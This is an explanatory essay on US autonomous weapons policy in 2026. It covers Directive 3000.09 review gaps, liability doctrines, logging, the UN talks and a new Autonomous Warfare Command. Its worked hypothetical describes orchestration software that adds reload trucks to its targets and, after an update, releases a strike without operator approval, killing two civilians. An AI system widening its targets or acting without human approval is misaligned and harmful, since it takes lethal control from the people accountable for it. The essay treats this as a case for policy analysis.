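The deputy defense secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. A provision of the 2026 defense act, listed in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, now requires the defense secretary to tell the defense committees in Congress about any waiver within 30 days. The notice must give the reason, the system and the duration, according to PolicyRisk's *Notification Requirements for Waivers Issued Under Department of Defense Guidance*. No waiver appears to have become public.

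It is hard to tell how useful the senior review has been. As of a 2019 congressional report cited by Lawfare, no weapon was known to have gone through it. A supplier can avoid the review by having a person choose the targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole attack alone, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to engage. A software setting or a standing instruction may therefore be all that determines whether a weapon is exempt or needs six senior approvals.

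All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including exempt ones, must go through realistic trials, with analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". For a swarm, that analysis should cover the group as well as each vehicle. After the first operational tests, the military must test any further change to make sure critical safety features still work. A change that gives the weapon a new operating state, or a new way of moving between states, may require more testing, up to a repeat of the operational tests for the whole system. The Pentagon's operational test office, which Hegseth cut to 30 civilian posts, decides how much more is needed.

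### The overdue update

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. No updated version appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the policy.

A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth that a hasty update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS that he was less concerned because he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. That is a good argument about faults that lose battles, but the military has a weaker incentive to find faults that mostly harm bystanders.

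Other Pentagon rules have also moved towards more autonomy and faster approval. In the targeting doctrine it revised in April, the military foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Vincent's (2026) *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* reports that Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone weapons in September and reissued a corrected copy in November. The original forbade the services to repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change created new risk, and it set a ten-day target for legal reviews. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, but mentions no such duty for an official who approves one. If approvals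 require no explanation, it will be harder to trace why a dangerous weapon was approved than why a safe one was rejected.

According to NOTUS, the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons.

### When the decision is spread over three products

The Department of Defense defines an operator as a person, so if an orchestrator picks a target and a drone strikes it, no operator has selected that target. The drone is then not working as a semi-autonomous weapon, even if it decides very little itself. On this reading, the drone, the mission software and the orchestrator together make up one autonomous weapon and need senior review together. It isn't clear that the department reads its directive on weapon systems this way. An orchestrator has no warhead, so its supplier could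 argue that it is planning software and falls outside the directive. Just Security warns that definitions built around the individual weapon will become harder to apply as weapons become parts of a network.

An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. The Pentagon has not published a list of examples for layered systems, but the text suggests roughly these answers:

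| Change | Senior review if a person selects every target | Senior review if software selects targets |
|---|---|---|
| New autopilot in the drone | No | Probably not, if missions and targets stay the same |
| Mission software from another company | No | Probably, because the algorithms differ |
| Recognition model retrained on a new type of target | No | Yes, if the target set differs substantially |
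| Same software moved from desert to city | No | Yes, if the environment differs substantially |
| Orchestrator allowed to choose targets | Yes, because the weapon becomes autonomous | Already under review |

The middle column shows a weakness. As long as a person selects the targets, a company can retrain the recognition model without senior review, even though retraining changes which objects appear on that person's screen and how the software labels them. Only the last change in that column requires a review, and a unit might make it by switching on a setting. The directive makes combatant commanders, who run operations in a region or a field such as special operations, responsible for preventing unapproved changes of this kind.

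Small updates are a problem for weapons in the right-hand column. A weapon needs review if it differs substantially from the version that the officials approved, so 20 minor updates can together make a review necessary. Somebody has to keep making that comparison across all three products, and the directive assigns monitoring to the part of the military that owns the weapon. In a Government Accountability Office survey, three of ten officials who worked on military AI projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

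During a mission, a target can also stop matching what the commander approved. Just Security describes a swarm sent to attack a particular formation of tanks that a scout had found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. At 30 kilometres per hour, each could be 10 kilometres away, anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. If the swarm searches that circle for tanks, it can easily hit ones that were never in the formation, in which case software has selected the target. It is unclear whether the original approval covers such a strike, or whether the commander who gave it would be responsible.

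### One strike, followed down the chain

Suppose a colonel orders a unit to stop enemy rocket launchers from firing on a bridge overnight. The colonel sets a search area and a time limit, and has a report that a curfew is keeping civilians off the roads. Company A's orchestrator turns the goal into tasks and adds reload trucks to the targets, because a launcher is useless without rockets. The operator approves a summary that reads "launchers and support vehicles".

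Company B's mission software picks the nearest drone, which has an old night camera. Company C built the drone and its recognition model, which labels a lorry full of irrigation pipes as a reload truck. The drone attacks and two people die. Three weeks earlier, the programme's management office had installed an update that let the orchestrator release strikes without further approval from the operator. The office had not requested a senior review.

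| | Knew | Controlled | Could have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel | The curfew report was a day old | Goal, area and time limit | Required approval of each strike |
| Operator | The summary of the plan | Approval, and an abort button | Asked what "support vehicles" meant |
| Programme office | The update removed an approval step | Which version was installed | Requested the review or left the setting off |
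| Testers | They had tested the three products separately | The test plan | Tested the whole chain at night |
| Company A | Its software could widen a list of targets | How goals became tasks | Shown the operator each addition |
| Company B | The drones had different cameras | How the software chose a drone | Matched the camera to the task |
| Company C | In daylight tests, the model mistook 2% of civilian lorries for military ones | Training data and warnings | Blocked night strikes with the old camera |

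The rate of such mistakes was predictable, even though nobody in the table could have predicted this particular strike. Suppose the area contains two reload trucks and 50 civilian lorries, and the model flags 90% of the trucks and 2% of the lorries. On average it flags 1.8 trucks and one lorry, so about 36% of the flagged vehicles are civilian. If the curfew leaves only five lorries on the roads, that share falls to about 5%. At night, with the old camera, the model might mistake 10% of lorries for reload trucks. With 50 lorries in the area, about 74% of the flagged vehicles would then be civilian.

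Company C had the error rate and the colonel had the traffic report, but nobody was responsible for combining them. The programme office seems most at fault, because it removed the step in which a person would have been shown the lorry and skipped the review that might have caught the problem. The colonel's share of the blame depends largely on whether anyone had explained the update. The operator is probably least to blame, having had only seconds to use the abort button and perhaps dozens of other vehicles to watch.

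### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that dividing the blame in this way misses a deeper problem. Andreas Matthias, in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), started from the principle that people are responsible for a machine only if they can control it and predict what it will do. A machine that learns follows rules that its makers did not write and cannot fully foresee, so it would be unfair to hold the maker or the operator responsible for the harm it causes. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody answers for some of what they do.

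Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, and he considered the programmers, the commander and the machine. If the programmers disclosed that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the people who chose to use it took on that risk. The commander did not choose the target and could not have predicted it. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it would mean nothing. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical.

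The weakest step is the demand for prediction. A gunner cannot predict where each shell will land, but still answers for firing near a village, because the spread of the shells is known. In the same way, the people in the example could have estimated how often the drone would hit a civilian lorry. Similarly, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that the moral question is whether these weapons distribute risk fairly, and that the public has a responsibility to regulate their design. But this reply needs a known error rate, and Company C had none for the old camera at night. If companies retrain their models every few days, much of the evidence about error rates will be out of date, and Matthias's argument regains some of its force.

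Another reply relies on command responsibility, but that doctrine makes commanders liable only for crimes their subordinates commit, and only if the commanders knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Software cannot commit a crime, so the doctrine does not cover the strike on the lorry. But the colonel also has a direct duty to take feasible precautions before an attack, including checking that the target is military. Relying on a day-old curfew report may have breached that duty, whatever the software did afterwards.

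A breach of that duty seldom leads to prison. The war crime of attacking civilians generally requires intent, although some courts have accepted recklessness. In 2015 the crew of a US gunship mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a building held by the Taliban and killed at least 42 people. The military disciplined 16 people but charged none with a crime. So a gap in criminal punishment already existed when people chose every target. Sparrow could answer that people at Kunduz at least made the mistake themselves, whereas no particular person made the drone's mistake.

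Marcus Schulzke, in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), replied to Sparrow that armies already divide responsibility between levels of command, and that autonomous weapons can fit into that system. In his view, the weapon's creators and its civilian and military superiors are then responsible. This describes the example well, but with seven parties, each share may be too small for anyone to face serious consequences. People may also blame whoever was nearest. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact. The operator on the dock in the June 2025 towing accident may be one, since the safety investigation traced the accident to that operator's slip, although the design had let a single message release the lock.

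The most practical answer is to assign duties of care in advance. Company A would have to show the operator every target its software adds, Company C would have to state the conditions under which its error rate holds, and the programme office would have to compare each update with the approved version. Investigators could then establish who broke a duty without deciding whose decision the strike was. Even if everyone did their duty, the drone might still hit the lorry. Such accidents happen with ordinary weapons too, and whether they are tolerable depends on how often they happen. Directive 3000.09 assigns many such duties to officials, but leaves the companies' duties mostly to their contracts.

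### What states and suppliers owe

A state can be responsible without anyone identifying a guilty individual. Under the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, a state answers for all acts by members of its armed forces, and launching a drone is such an act. But the state is responsible only if the strike broke a rule, and a government can argue that it took every feasible precaution and made an honest mistake.

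Victims of military mistakes have few ways to establish responsibility in American courts. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew mistook it for a fighter, although the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that it was climbing. Relatives sued the United States and the companies that had built Aegis. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992) because they arose from combat. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

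Suppliers have a second defence, from the Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The last condition gives Company C a good reason to report the problem with the camera. The first is hard to apply to machine learning. Officials can specify that a model must recognise 95% of launchers, but they cannot inspect the trained network as they would a drawing of a helicopter hatch, the part at issue in *Boyle*. A court might therefore decide that the government had approved a result and not a design.

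It is also unclear how far the combat exception protects suppliers. A case about whether it covers a contractor that broke the military's instructions reached the Supreme Court in 2025. The government has simpler remedies, since it can withhold payment or end a contract.

Recent US policy shifts control from suppliers to the government, and some responsibility should move with it. The White House memorandum requires contracts or other means that prevent companies from disabling, degrading or materially modifying, without government approval, any AI system that US forces depend on. In January Hegseth had also ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Congressional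 Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that President Trump told federal agencies on 27 February to stop using the company's technology.

The government reasonably argues that a supplier should not be able to switch off a weapon during a battle. But this means that if Company C discovers the fault in the night camera after delivery, it has to ask the government before those strikes can be blocked. An official who takes a month to answer becomes responsible for what the fault causes during that month.

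### What the logs must record

Nobody can enforce these duties unless investigators can reconstruct what happened. The Department of Defense directive requires weapons to use technology and data sources that the relevant staff can audit and explain, but it does not list what they must record. Pentagon rules in force since 8 September 2026 make developers fully accountable for code that AI writes. They also require a record of the models, versions and significant datasets used to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Those records would show how Company B built its program, but not why the program sent that drone.

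To reconstruct the strike on the lorry, investigators would need:

- the colonel's order in its original words, and every task the software derived from it
- the software version and settings in each layer, and who last changed them
- the drones that the mission software considered, and its reason for choosing one
- the image that the recognition model received, with the label, the score and the score needed to attack
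- what the operator's screen showed, and when
- any attempt to cancel, and how each layer responded

The first item would show where the reload trucks came in. The fourth would let investigators run the same model on the same image and on thousands of similar ones to find out whether the mistake was isolated or recurring.

The clocks also have to agree. If the drone's clock is two seconds behind the operator's, the logs may not show whether a cancellation arrived before the drone committed to the attack. The logs also need to record when a sensor collected each piece of evidence and when each program handled it. In a simulation by Borghoff and colleagues, software gave old evidence a new time stamp, which shows how easily a log could be misleading.

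A one-way attack drone destroys its memory when it hits the target. It could send a last image before impact, which would take 1.6 seconds for a 200-kilobyte file over a one-megabit-per-second link, but jamming may prevent even that. A commander could forbid any strike whose record cannot be transmitted, but that would rule out many of the missions for which armed forces want autonomy. The compromise is to keep thorough records in the layers that survive and mark what is missing, so that nobody mistakes a gap for evidence that nothing went wrong.

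Getting access to the full record may be the hardest part, because three companies and a military unit would each hold some of it. The companies may call their parts trade secrets and the military may classify its part, so a contract should settle beforehand who can read the whole record.

### The UN talks up to November 2026

International law on these weapons still consists of general rules. States have discussed specific ones for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a new rule. In 2019 they endorsed the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines, but they did not specify which humans.

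The review conference in Geneva ran from 16 November 2026 until early on 21 November. An expert group had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on its legal status, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding text. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Russia dragged out the proceedings, while Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing The Guardian.

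India and China had taken cautious positions earlier. India voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, and China abstained. In a 2022 paper, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that, among other things, could not be stopped once started. The ban would exclude any weapon with a working abort button, including the drone in the example.

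The conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

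The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. Such a treaty would face the same difficulty as Directive 3000.09, because predictability depends on the whole combination of products. A drone that passes a national review with one company's mission software may behave differently with another's, and negotiators would have to decide whether changing the software makes it a new weapon.

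### A new command for autonomous warfare

The United States is reorganising its chain of authority. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that on 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, with "service-like authorities" and a target date of 1 October 2027. Each military service will also set up its own component command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

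The services now generally buy and test weapons and train the crews, while combatant commanders decide how to use them. Directive 3000.09 divides duties the same way. Hegseth wants the new command to "fuse procurement with operations at scale". US Special Operations Command already has some power to buy its own equipment, and the directive gives its commander the same design and testing duties as the services. The new command may receive similar duties, but the directive dates from 2023 and does not mention it.

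In the example, the programme office and the colonel's unit might then both answer to one four-star officer, which would make it harder for them to blame each other. The drawback is that an organisation under pressure to field weapons quickly would also judge whether an update needed senior review. The senior officials outside the command would be the main check on that judgement, unless the revised directive reduces their role.

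The people setting up the command wrote in a letter of 19 October that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems the military expands or cuts, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Each regional commander could also choose a different mix of systems. That suits the different conditions in Europe and the Pacific, but it means more combinations of vehicles and software, and more people who must know which combinations the Pentagon has approved.

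None of this has yet changed who can order a strike, and it isn't clear whether the new commander will direct attacks or supply vehicles and crews to the regional commanders. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set a deadline of 7 January for sending the president a candidate for commander. Congress must authorise a new combatant command of this kind, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support there is doubtful. If Congress does not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" under the memo. The secretary's own orders would then divide duties between the new command and everyone else, and a later secretary could change those orders without a vote.
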